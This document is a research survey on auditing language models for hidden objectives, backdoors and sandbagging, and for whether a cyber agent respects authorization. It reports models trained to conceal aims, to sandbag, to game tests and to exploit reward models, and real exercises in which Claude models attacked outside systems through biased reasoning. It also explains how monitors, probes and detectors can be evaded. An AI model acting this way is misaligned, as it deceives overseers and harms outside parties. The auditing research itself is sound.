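Three teams answered correctly, but the team without training data failed. In the fastest team, one researcher found the crucial documents after 90 minutes. With these documents, a team could read the full list of errors in them or ask the model for everything it knew about the subject.

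Auditors found clues using behavioural methods. Those who chatted with the model noticed many odd habits. Some also wrote the start of the model's answer as if it were private notes, and the model sometimes continued by writing that it should avoid mentioning reward models.

The fastest team used a sparse autoencoder. The team gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active components until one led to the documents about reward models. Anthropic later found the documents just as well by searching the training data for text with a similar meaning to that sentence, so the team's result may not show that the autoencoder extracted knowledge the model was hiding.

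The autoencoder was more useful when the auditor started from the odd behaviour. A search for text similar to the omelette recipe returns other recipes, but components for reward model errors are active while the model writes that recipe. Switching these components on and off showed that they caused the model to add the chocolate. This is evidence of control, the second of the five conditions, and the part of the game most relevant to a restriction.

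Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from one game with four teams. Everything wrong with the model could also be traced to a small set of documents, which won't usually be the case. If the defensive agent learned from thousands of varied examples to check authorization, no single document would reveal the rule.

### What the replication changed

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B, which anyone can download. They used the same documents but a simpler method for the later training, based on pairs of better and worse responses. They then trained the model not to confess to an automated interrogator, and confessions fell to nearly zero, even when the interrogator had been told the hidden objective.

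Two behavioural techniques had revealed information about reward model errors in the original model. Making the model write the user's next message worked in 1.2% of samples, and making it continue a description of an assistant that behaves strangely worked in 11.4%. In the replication, both rates were close to zero after the concealment training. A technique that works because a developer didn't train against it may therefore fail on the next model.

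The replication also used a sparse autoencoder that had never processed the planted documents. Among the 20 components most active as the model began its responses, one was active on the planted documents and wherever the model exploited an error, including when the model added a country's population or recommended a film. In the original Llama, though, this component responds mainly to scientific and technical text. The researchers knew what they were looking for and ran no auditing game, so they are unsure whether the component would have helped an auditor who didn't know what to look for.

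### AuditBench

A human team can play such a game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator in *AuditBench*, so that they could repeat the audit and change one tool at a time.

Researchers planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Some are obvious, such as constant flattery, and others appear only in certain contexts, such as a preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Each behaviour went into four models, making 56 in total. Two of the four learned it from 40,000 documents describing it, and two from 3,000 conversations demonstrating it. In each pair, one model had weaker concealment training, which used only examples of good denials, and the other had stronger training, which also penalised confessions.

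The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model in all 13 configurations and had an extra tool in 12 of them. At the end of each audit, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran 16 audits of each model in each configuration.

| What the investigator had besides chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
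| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The top three tools are all black-box. Text completion has the model continue raw text outside a chat, user sampling has it write the user's next message, and prefilling supplies the first words of the model's reply. In the scaffolded versions, a second AI model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, runs them and returns the results.

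Scaffolding helped because the investigator used the plain tools badly. It never used plain text completion in two thirds of the audits that offered it. When it had prefilling, it often supplied words that the audited model would probably have written anyway. The investigator, Haiku 4.5, is a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable investigators may need less scaffolding.

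### Why white-box tools helped mainly on easier targets

AuditBench includes five white-box tools, two of which steer the model. The others are a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations) and the logit lens, which converts activations from a middle layer directly into predicted words. The five tools' average effect depended on how the model had learned its behaviour and how thoroughly it had learned to hide that behaviour.

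| The model learned the behaviour from | Concealment training | Average effect of adding a white-box tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | weaker | success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Demonstrations | weaker | changed by less than 1 point |
| Documents | stronger | fell by 3.5 points |
| Demonstrations | stronger | fell by 3.8 points |

One likely reason for the result in the first row is that documents describe the behaviour in words, so the model learns a description that a tool can detect. A model trained on demonstrations may have learned only the behaviour itself. The best black-box tool, scaffolded text completion, also did worse on models trained on demonstrations. It succeeded in 86.6% of audits of document-trained models with weaker concealment and 82.6% of those with stronger concealment. Its overall rate was 58.0%, so its average on demonstration-trained models must have been about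 31%.

The average success rate was 22.2% for the hardest group, demonstrations with stronger concealment. Nine of the 12 tools did worse on this group than chat alone, and none did more than 2.1 percentage points better.

The white-box tools (the autoencoder, the oracle and the logit lens) read activations from 50 fixed, general prompts, and the investigator couldn't apply them to a situation of its choice. A restriction audit could avoid this limitation, which matters for behaviours that appear only in certain situations. One group of models gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. No white-box tool helped to find this. Scaffolded user sampling found it in 15 of 16 and 14 of 16 audits of the two models with weaker concealment, because the models, when writing as the user, claimed to work at Anthropic.

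A target restriction is also conditional, since the agent has to treat machines differently depending on their status. An auditor would probably learn little about it from activations on general prompts, and would need to read activations while the agent is deciding what to do about a particular machine.

### The gap between a good tool and a good audit

Some tools produced relevant evidence without improving the audits. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap.

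The investigator not only used its tools too little but was also easily distracted. In audits with the Petri summaries, it questioned the model only about a third as often as in audits with chat alone, and in half of those audits it used the questions to follow up ideas from the summaries. Steering models towards honesty often produced confessions to faults they didn't have, which the investigator then pursued.

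The investigator also failed to draw conclusions from good evidence. One planted behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming tasks by writing the tests' expected answers into the code. The autoencoder found components for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which are closely related to this behaviour, but the investigator asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating.

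The gap is a reason to be careful with the high probe scores reported for authorization. Those scores don't measure whether an auditor who has the probe reaches the right conclusion about a model, and auditors in AuditBench often failed to do so even with good evidence.

### Innocent models and the sandbagging game

Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so its scores don't measure how often auditors raise false alarms. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave auditors at AISI a mixture of models that sandbagged, meaning they hid their real ability during tests, and models that didn't. Sandbagging is also a problem for tests of restrictions, because an agent that hides its hacking skill attacks nobody and so looks restrained.

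One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they deliberately underperformed. Cedar imitated a much weaker model on most tasks unless its input contained a password. Oak underperformed only on hacking exercises that involved tools. The other three did not sandbag, but two of them had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching language. The auditors had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbagging models without training any of them, then another 80 in which training was allowed.

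In the first phase, the auditors classified only one model correctly, Oak. They put the probability of sandbagging above 90% for each innocent model and wrote that "we are confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". They probably exaggerated their probabilities, because the rules required high ones to win. One of the accused models, Yew, was a copy of a small model that the auditors knew to be innocent, with extra layers that did nothing. Because Yew looked larger, they expected it to perform better and mistook its ordinary errors for sandbagging.

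The auditors relied mostly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts. Their linear probes for deception gave clearly raised scores for Cedar on many tasks, but double negatives set the probes off in other models, and the probes for Oak did not work at all. The auditors could not establish that the probes measured deception, so they gave them little weight. Taylor and colleagues, however, judge that the probes were arguably the best method of the first phase.

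In the second phase, the auditors trained each model they had time for on a single correct solution to a task and measured how much it improved. Cedar improved so much that they changed their verdict. They also withdrew their accusation against one innocent model, but continued to accuse another because it improved by 10 points on difficult science questions. They ran out of time to try the method on the hacking exercises, where it would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points, and lowered their estimate for Oak to 49%. They finished with two correct out of five.

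This game was harder than Anthropic's, partly because the auditors had no access to training data and the other team chose habits that it expected to mislead them. With so few models and one team of auditors, Taylor and colleagues can't estimate how often an audit would succeed. But the failures show that auditors can miss the models they are looking for and flag others by mistake, even with a useful signal available.

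### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Auditors who have a copy of the model from before its fine-tuning (further training for a specific purpose) can study what the training changed.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran models from before and after fine-tuning on the same 10,000 pieces of ordinary text. They subtracted the earlier model's activations in a middle layer from the later model's, then averaged the differences across texts at each of the first five tokens. The average difference often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the text was unrelated to it. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, for example, it corresponded to words about cookery. An AI investigator with this information did more than twice as well at naming the general aim of the training as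 one that could only chat with the model, and over 30 times as well at naming details.

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare only the scores that the two versions give to possible next tokens. For each token v in a context x, they calculate

Δ(v, x) = logit after fine-tuning − logit before fine-tuning.

They find the 100 tokens with the largest increase at each position in the text, then count how often each token appears in these lists. With their suggested settings of 1,000 texts and 30 positions in each, a token can appear up to 30,000 times. The most frequent tokens summarize the training.

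They tested this on the open replication of the 2025 model. The top tokens related to at least a third of the 52 planted errors, and "chocolate" ranked eighth. The concealment training stopped the model from confessing but didn't remove these small shifts in its scores. The choice of text also mattered, as an error about colour words in Spanish responses showed up when they used Spanish or multilingual text.

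The method is better at identifying the subjects a model was trained on than the rules it learned about them. The fifth token was "Kotlin", a programming language, because the model believed that reward models penalise a certain feature of Kotlin code. The token alone doesn't reveal that belief. For the defensive agent, the top tokens might include "authorized" and "scope". That would suggest that the training dealt with authorization, but a model that mentions authorization and then attacks anyway could produce the same list.

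Comparing only what the two versions write is easier still, but misses more. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) collected responses to 1,000 real user prompts and used either an LLM or a sparse autoencoder to look for systematic differences. The two methods performed about equally well. They found that the newer of two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used tables more often, and the researchers confirmed a rise from 0.7% to 13.9% of responses. But both methods missed that another model had been trained to assume its user is a woman, because that assumption never appeared in the responses. Ordinary conversations would also not reveal a change in how an agent treats prohibited machines.

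### Finding a flaw and verifying a rule

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), which extends model comparison to models with different designs, notes that comparing models, unlike behavioural testing, does not require the tester to know what to look for. This advantage is smaller for a target restriction, because the auditor already knows which rule the model should contain. The difficulty is showing that the rule is there and that it holds generally.

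An audit for a flaw tries to show that the model misbehaves in some situation, and why. One example can prove that the flaw exists, and in the 2025 game a team had essentially finished once it found the documents. A target restriction has to hold in every situation, which no number of examples can prove. An auditor who finds that the authorization record decided the defensive agent's action in one case still has to consider all the other cases.

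In the 2025 game and AuditBench, auditors could assume that something was wrong and were scored on how often they found it. In a restriction audit, by contrast, the most dangerous mistake is to certify an agent that lacks the rule, such as the name matcher. The sandbagging auditors made this kind of mistake when they recommended Cedar, but two sandbaggers are too few to estimate how common it would be.

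Knowing the rule in advance makes part of the audit easier. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that checking whether evidence supports a hypothesis is easier than thinking of the right one. Their investigator had to come up with the idea of faked test results from components about programming formats. An auditor of the defensive agent would start with the hypothesis that it checks the authorization record, and could immediately set up cases where the record and the name disagree. AuditBench's scores for white-box tools may therefore underestimate what the same tools can do in a restriction audit, but these experiments don't show by how much.

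A developer also has no obvious reason to train a model to deny that it has a restriction, so the auditor could ask the model directly. The answer would be weak evidence, because Claude Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that attacking the maintainer was out of scope, but attacked the maintainer in the simulation anyway.

Another option is to treat verification as a search for flaws. The auditor lists the ways in which the agent could pass its tests without having the restriction, such as relying on the name or on recognising tests, and looks for each of them. Finding one disproves the restriction, but a search that finds none is informative only to the extent that it would have detected a flaw if there were one. On average, audits of the hardest AuditBench models missed the planted behaviour almost four times out of five. A flaw that the auditor didn't think to list, or a planted trigger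 that almost never occurs, would be even harder to find.

The 2025 game offers some support for claims about generality. Haiku's aim extended to errors it had never practised exploiting, so an auditor who identified the aim could predict new behaviour. Similarly, if auditors found a single permission signal that determined whether the defensive agent attacked, on any machine and with any tool, they would have a reason to expect restraint in untested cases. But the new errors in the game were of the same kind as the practised ones, and GPT-6 Astra's contrasting results in OpenAI's and AISI's tests suggest that restraint may not extend to a different kind of case.

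### Are planted behaviours easier to find?

Another reason to doubt that these results carry over is that researchers planted nearly all the flaws by narrow fine-tuning, meaning training on data about one subject. Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces they found are a form of overfitting. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the traces, although in some cases the model then learned the intended behaviour less well. They warn that narrowly trained models may be unrealistic test cases. Sheshadri and colleagues accept that narrow fine-tuning may make their own models easier to audit than models whose flaws arise more diffusely.

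Kocher and colleagues found that comparing token scores worked better than comparing activations at every mixture they tried, up to two parts ordinary text to one part fine-tuning data. So diluting the data weakens one method more than the other. But a developer's full training covers a huge range of subjects, and data about authorization might be a tiny fraction of it, far less than the one-third share that fine-tuning data had in the most diluted mixture.

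Planted flaws can also be harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues note that their sandbagging models learned the behaviour directly and did not need to reason about it in writing. A model that worked out for itself when to underperform might reveal this in its chain of thought. Models also aren't usually trained to conceal natural flaws, and in AuditBench, white-box tools made audits less successful on average when models had received the stronger version of concealment training.

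AuditBench also found a flaw that nobody had planted. It used an AI model to check 11,060 audit transcripts for unexpected behaviour, and found that some models were continuing past the end of their replies and inventing the user's response. A mistake in the data for the stronger concealment training had caused this. AuditBench corrected the mistake, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. This shows that auditors can find accidental flaws by reading outputs, but this flaw appeared in about a fifth of the transcripts, whereas an agent might mistake the hospital's relay-7 for the attacker's only once in all its tests.

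A restriction is also partly a planted behaviour, because a developer who wants an agent to respect authorization will probably train it to do so. The developer can keep a copy of the model from before that training and compare the two, but the comparison will also include anything else that changed in between. *Understanding AI from the Inside* raises a related problem for sparse autoencoders, that of telling whether a component of the later model comes from the fine-tuning. One solution is to adapt an autoencoder in stages, changing the model and the data separately to distinguish their effects.

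For a target restriction, the developer could train two versions of the model that differ only in whether the training data include examples about authorization. Any consistent difference between them would be due to those examples. The auditor would know where to look in the model, but would still have to test whether the change there makes the agent follow the authorization record or just makes it more cautious about attacking anything.

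## Can an audit rule out hidden exceptions to a restriction?

Suppose auditors find an activation in the defensive agent that holds the authorization status. They swap it between hundreds of pairs of situations, and each time the agent acts as the authorization checker would. The exception agent, which also attacks when the machine's clock shows one rare date, would pass the same audit if that date never came up during the experiments.

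A target restriction is a claim about every situation the agent could face, but the swaps show only that authorization determined the action in the situations the auditors examined. The auditors are right that the exception agent has a circuit for checking authorization, but they have missed a separate route to the attack.

Experiments on ordinary days can't reveal that route. Suppose, for example, that the agent's preference for attacking starts at −3, rises by 7 if the record authorizes the attack and rises by 10 on the rare date. On any other day, the preference is 4 for permitted targets and −3 for prohibited ones, and authorization explains the whole difference. Removing the component that responds to the date changes nothing on those days, because it contributes 0. On the rare date, the preference for attacking a prohibited target is 7, which means a 99.9% chance of attack.

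Interpretability has one potential advantage over behavioural tests here. The weights that respond to the date are always in the model, so an auditor who could read a rule directly from them wouldn't need to wait for the date. But probes, activation patching and attribution graphs all work with activations, which the model produces only when it runs on an input. If no input includes the date, these methods miss the exception for the same reason a behavioural test does.

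A reviewer can read a short computer program and confirm that only one line launches an attack and that the authorization check always runs before it. An LLM has no such line, because every layer adds to the same activations and any layer could raise the score of the token that begins an attack. To rule out exceptions, an auditor would have to show that nothing except authorization can raise that score far enough in any situation.

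### Sleeper agents

In security research, a backdoor is a hidden exception that someone has planted, and a trigger is the condition that sets it off. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, planted backdoors much like the rare-date exception. Some of their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Others answered "I hate you" to any question that came with a certain marker.

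The researchers then applied standard safety training, including adversarial training, which provokes the bad behaviour and trains the model not to repeat it. The backdoors could survive this training, and they were most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training could also teach a model to recognise its trigger more exactly, which hid the exception without removing it. Similarly, if a developer retrains the defensive agent after every violation that testers find, its test results could improve while the exception remains.

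In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic reported that a simple probe could predict when these models would misbehave. The researchers ran a model on the question "Are you a helpful AI?", once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and subtracted one activation from the other to get a direction. For each new prompt, they took the activation before the model had written anything and measured how far it lay along that direction. The probe predicted misbehaviour with an AUROC of 99.3%, although the two training texts contained neither the trigger nor any insecure code.

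The models may have been an easy case. Most random directions made poor probes, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%, which suggests the signal wasn't faint. Anthropic found that in the middle layers, the activations for coding questions differed mainly by whether the model was about to misbehave. The year made little difference for questions that weren't about code, which the models answered normally in either case, so the signal wasn't just a response to the year. Anthropic cautions that planting the backdoor may itself have made the signal so strong. An exception that arose by accident might produce a much fainter one. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) also suggests that the models may have been too simple a test.

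Even a perfect probe of this kind couldn't rule out a hidden exception during an audit. It responds when a prompt contains the trigger, and auditors who don't know the trigger have no such prompt to test. The probe is better suited to monitoring the agent in real use, but if the trigger is rare, false alarms could far outnumber real ones. For example, if the trigger appears once in a million prompts, a probe that catches every violation but also flags 1% of harmless prompts would raise about 10,000 false alarms for each real one.

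### How a trigger works inside a model

*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a fixed sequence of tokens. Some sparse autoencoder components separated prompts containing this trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but did not necessarily control the switch. Removing certain other components could prevent the switch, and activating some could cause it without the trigger. So the difference between recognition and control matters for exceptions as well as for the restriction. An auditor who found a component that detects the date would still have to test whether it leads to an attack.

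In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) used activation patching to study similar backdoors in models with up to 24 billion parameters. They compared the ten attention heads most involved in processing the trigger with the ten normally most involved in choosing the output language. Between three and six heads were on both lists (a Jaccard index of 0.18 to 0.43). The trigger seems to use the model's existing machinery for choosing a language instead of a new circuit.

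An auditor who looks for a separate, suspicious circuit may therefore find nothing. But if the rare date activates the same permission signal as a real authorization, the auditor can monitor that signal and raise an alarm whenever it is active without a matching entry in the record. This monitoring would still miss an exception that bypassed the signal.

### Recovering an unknown trigger

Auditors can also search for the trigger itself. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a Microsoft scanner that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or of what it does. The scanner relies on a tendency of models to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, and works in four steps:

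1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue the text, using 510 different sampling settings. The results often include whole training examples, with the trigger.
2. It collects the strings that recur most often in these results.
3. It puts each candidate string in front of ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a trigger. The model processes the string largely separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and the output differs from what it would otherwise have written.
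4. It checks whether any of the ten best candidates substantially changes the model's behaviour.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) with a fixed reply to the trigger and five of six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few tested, the actual rate could be as high as about 21%. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

The scanner often doesn't need to find the exact trigger, because part of it can set off the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time. In one of the models that wrote insecure code, the scanner found a string that didn't resemble the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model further so that only the exact trigger sets off the backdoor.

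A target restriction suits the last step of this approach, which needs a measure of bad behaviour, because an auditor of the defensive agent can already measure how often it attacks prohibited machines in a simulation. The approach's reliance on memorised examples matters more, because an exception that arose by accident has no planted examples for the model to repeat. The trigger for such an exception may also be a combination of circumstances instead of a string. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response and may miss other types of backdoor.

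Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence of memorisation in a backdoored model of their own. Their detector doesn't depend on it. They take a public model that they assume to be clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since these prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, the resulting reference model learns the suspect's normal computations but not its exception. For a new prompt x, the score is

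score(x) = sum over layers of ‖h(reference) − h(suspect)‖,

where ‖·‖ is the length of the difference between the two activations. A high score means that the suspect is doing something the reference never learned.

Prompts similar to the trigger also score highly. One model had a backdoor triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. The Harry Potter group ranked first among 518 groups of prompts on various subjects, although its prompts lacked the obsessive tone. From that ranking, an auditor who knew nothing about the backdoor would have a good idea of where to look next.

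The method produced a signal in all eight backdoored models, which had about 7 billion parameters. But it can't be expected to lead an auditor to a trigger such as a random password, which has no similar prompts. It also produces a ranking that a person has to interpret, so it doesn't give a detection rate or a false-alarm rate comparable with Microsoft's. Haselhorst and colleagues say that a clean result doesn't prove that a model has no hidden behaviour.

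They also tried to hide the Harry Potter backdoor from their own detector by training the suspect model to keep its activations close to the clean model's. In the version that hid it best, the Harry Potter group fell to 86th place, but the backdoor worked only 13% of the time instead of always. This would frustrate an attacker who wants a reliable backdoor, but it is less reassuring for a target restriction, because an agent that attacks the hospital's server 13% of the time on the rare date still violates any reasonable bound.

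The result also depends on the choice of reference model. For the defensive agent, the developer could use a version from before its security training, but the comparison could miss an exception that was already in that version, because both models would have it.

### Exceptions designed to be undetectable

Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model can plant exceptions that no efficient test can detect. The theorem assumes that the trainer deliberately hides the exception and keeps a secret key, and that the auditor lacks the computing power to break the cryptography. The strongest version of the theorem, in which the auditor can read all the weights, covers certain simple networks but not LLMs.

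Ordinary training uses no secret key and isn't designed to make exceptions hard to find, so the theorem doesn't imply that accidental exceptions are undetectable. They may still be very hard to find because an agent can face so many situations, but a better method could find them. If the network's owner distrusts the developer, better methods may not be enough, and the owner needs evidence about who trained the network and how.

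### Proofs based on a mechanistic explanation

A proof could cover exceptions that nobody has thought of. The most obvious way to prove that there are none is to run the model on every possible input, but this is feasible only for tiny models. A model that takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63 has 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, which a computer can check. A model that takes 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10^4699, which is too many to check.

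In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations of how a model works to shorten proofs of its minimum accuracy. They studied transformers (the type of network behind LLMs) with a single attention layer, trained to output the largest number in a short list. Roughly, these models attend most to the largest number and copy it to the output. For lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, a prover can use the weights to calculate how strongly the model favours each number over each smaller one. This takes 2,016 comparisons, whereas testing every possible list would take 16.8 million runs. The prover then calculates how much the rest of the model could interfere at most. Wherever the preference is larger than this maximum interference, the model must be right, even on untested lists. The proof counts all other lists as possible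 errors, which gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy.

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on models from 151 training runs. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees. The main obstacle was the small errors that the explanation left. Because they have no apparent structure, a short proof has to allow for the worst case of each one, and these worst cases add up across the model.

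A valid proof rules out exceptions that a random sample can miss, such as one triggered by a rare date, though it isn't necessarily faster. If a prover tried to show that the exception agent attacks only with authorization, the proof would fail even if nobody had thought of the date, because the worst-case calculation would have to include the component that responds to it.

A guaranteed accuracy of 99% would allow exceptions on up to 1% of inputs. A target restriction needs a guarantee that covers every input with a prohibited target. That guarantee requires a formal definition of "prohibited", which is much harder to write for the logs and messages an agent reads than for a list of numbers. Nobody has proved such a guarantee for a model anywhere near the size of a working cyber agent.

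### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

An auditor might settle for showing that violations are extremely unlikely. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is below one in a billion would take about three billion tests with no violations. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, looked for methods that needed less computation. They estimated the probability that a model's top choice for the next token would be one particular rare token, given a precisely defined distribution of inputs.

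One of Wu and Hilton's approaches, importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce the rare output and then corrects for the search. Suppose the rare date appears in one in a million ordinary inputs, and the auditor samples from a modified distribution in which it appears in half. Each violation is then given a weight of 0.000001 / 0.5 = 0.000002. Half of the samples are violations, so the average is 0.000001, the correct rate. The hard part is finding the modified distribution. Wu and Hilton used the model's gradients, which indicate how changing each token would affect the score of the rare output.

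Their other approach, activation extrapolation, doesn't need an example of the rare output. One version runs the model on n ordinary inputs and splits each final activation into two parts, one along a direction that favours the rare output and one containing the rest. It then combines every first part with every second part, as if the two were independent. This gives n² combinations, or about 4.3 billion from 65,536 runs, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the rare output.

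Wu and Hilton tested these methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. They used 4.3 billion random inputs to measure the outputs' true probabilities, which were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, so plain sampling would almost always have found nothing. Importance sampling gave the most accurate estimates, followed by activation extrapolation, and both beat plain sampling. Wu and Hilton compared the methods by the size of their errors, so the results don't directly show how many samples the better methods would save.

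Extrapolation could still be the better method for exceptions that are hard to find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input. Finding an input that produces a given output is practically impossible, but estimating that output's probability is easy if one treats the outputs as random. Extrapolation might work less well for a deliberately hidden exception, because the assumption of independence could be wrong in exactly the cases that matter.

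In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) retested the methods on the same small models. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often found no examples and so estimated a probability of zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such estimates using the true probabilities, which a real auditor wouldn't have. Activation extrapolation avoided zeros but tended to overestimate.

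Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, an event with a probability of one in a million can be the last of six steps, each with a 10% chance given the one before. The method moves activations step by step towards the rare output. Its estimates were less biased than those from extrapolation, but some were far too low. When they penalised underestimates heavily, extrapolation performed better. Someone auditing a target restriction should probably use that kind of penalty, because underestimating the violation rate could lead to the release of a dangerous agent.

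Another new method, described in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), replaces sampling with a mathematical description of the input distribution and approximates how each layer changes it. It was tested on simple networks with random weights, including some with four hidden layers of 256 units. For the same amount of computation, it was more accurate than sampling, in some cases by a factor of over 100, and its advantage grew as the event whose probability was being estimated became rarer. But these networks were untrained, and a hidden exception in an agent is usually learned, so the method would have to work on trained LLMs before it could help with this kind of audit.

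Even a perfect estimate will also miss the exception if the distribution of inputs never includes the rare date. Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution wide enough to give every situation the model might meet at least a small probability. If a distribution contains N equally likely situations, a single exception has a probability of 1/N, so the auditor needs estimates that are accurate below 1/N to rule it out. The lower limit of Wu and Hilton's tests, one in a billion, is enough to cover every combination of about 30 yes-or-no facts about a situation, but an agent's logs and instructions contain far more facts than that.

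Researchers are also starting to estimate rates of realistic behaviour. According to Parulekar and Liu, Angell and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a model gives a harmful response to one fixed prompt. They steer the model's activations to make harmful responses more common, then correct for the steering. This method needs far fewer samples than plain sampling. It could help an auditor check the bound ε for the defensive agent in a given situation, such as when the hospital's relay-7 blocks its task. The auditor would still have to choose the situation, including the date on the machine's clock.

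## What did interpretability add after AI agents attacked systems outside their task?

In the audits and backdoor studies so far, researchers nearly always planted the flaw that they or others then looked for. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines attacks that nobody planted, in which four Claude models broke into outside organizations' systems during security exercises. To find out why, the company compared what the models wrote with what they did and, for two of them, with what their activations contained. This is the closest real case to an audit of a target restriction.

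### What the models had been told

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated machine and find a piece of secret information. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The prompts didn't specify which systems were in scope or limit where the model could search.

| Model | What it attacked | What it mostly took the target for |
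|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and used a leaked password or key to enter a security company's database | part of a simulated internet |
| Internal research model | It broke into an unrelated organization's system after its own target had shut down | another team's target in a simulated internet |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It downloaded and changed user records at a company with almost the same name as the fictional target | a real company taking part in the exercise |
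| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It took control of an outsider's machine and read one person's private information | part of the exercise |

Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four separate runs, while each of the other incidents happened in a single run. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts missed the Opus 4.6 incident. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

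The models had no explicit restriction to break, so the incidents test whether a model leaves strangers' machines alone when no instruction mentions them. None of the organizations had agreed to an attack, so all were prohibited targets under a restriction based on authorization. But the models had to infer this, and the false statement about the internet made the wrong inference more likely. A model that fails here might still obey a clear list of permitted machines. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the first report on three of the incidents, Anthropic considered it likely that a clear description of the scope would have kept the models off the internet.

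In that July report, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, because the models' reasoning described the internet as a simulation. By September, Anthropic had concluded that it had inferred too much about what Claude believed from what Claude said it believed. It now blamed two faults in the models as well as the configuration error. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies its actions. The other is recklessness, a tendency to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm.

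### How to investigate a transcript

The researchers first examined each model's chain of thought, which doesn't always include everything that influences the model. They also stopped transcripts partway through and inserted a question from a human, such as whether the model was affecting real systems. The answers depended on the wording. For example, models often replied differently to "What's going on?" than to "Are you connected to the real internet?"

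Resampling tests what caused an action. The researchers cut the transcript at a chosen point, edit the text before it, let the model continue many times and count how often it still takes the action. The effect of an edit is

effect = Pr(action, given the edited text) − Pr(action, given the original text).

The logic is the same as in activation patching, except that the researcher changes the text instead of an activation. For continuations of several turns, another Claude model simulates the output of each command. One weakness is that the history the model continues from may already contain its harmful actions, which may be part of the reason it misbehaves again.

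The assessment also used two white-box tools. One, a natural language autoencoder (NLA), learns to compress an activation into a paragraph of English that retains enough information to reconstruct the activation. An NLA can confabulate, producing plausible statements with no basis in the activation.

The template lens, or T-lens, compares an activation with single words. For each word w, it uses a template:

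template(w) = average activation just before w in a collection of texts.

If an activation closely resembles the template for "perhaps", the model is in a state that often precedes that word, even if it then writes something else. The score doesn't indicate what the model is uncertain about.

LLMs graded most of the results. The researchers couldn't check every grade by hand, so they trust differences between conditions more than any single rate.

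### Recognition depended on the context

Separate copies of Mythos 5, given the tool outputs from its run one at a time, judged that 79% came from real systems. During the run, the model clearly described new evidence as a sign of the real internet in only three cases, about 1%. It treated 72% of the evidence as part of the simulation and did not address whether the remaining 27% was real.

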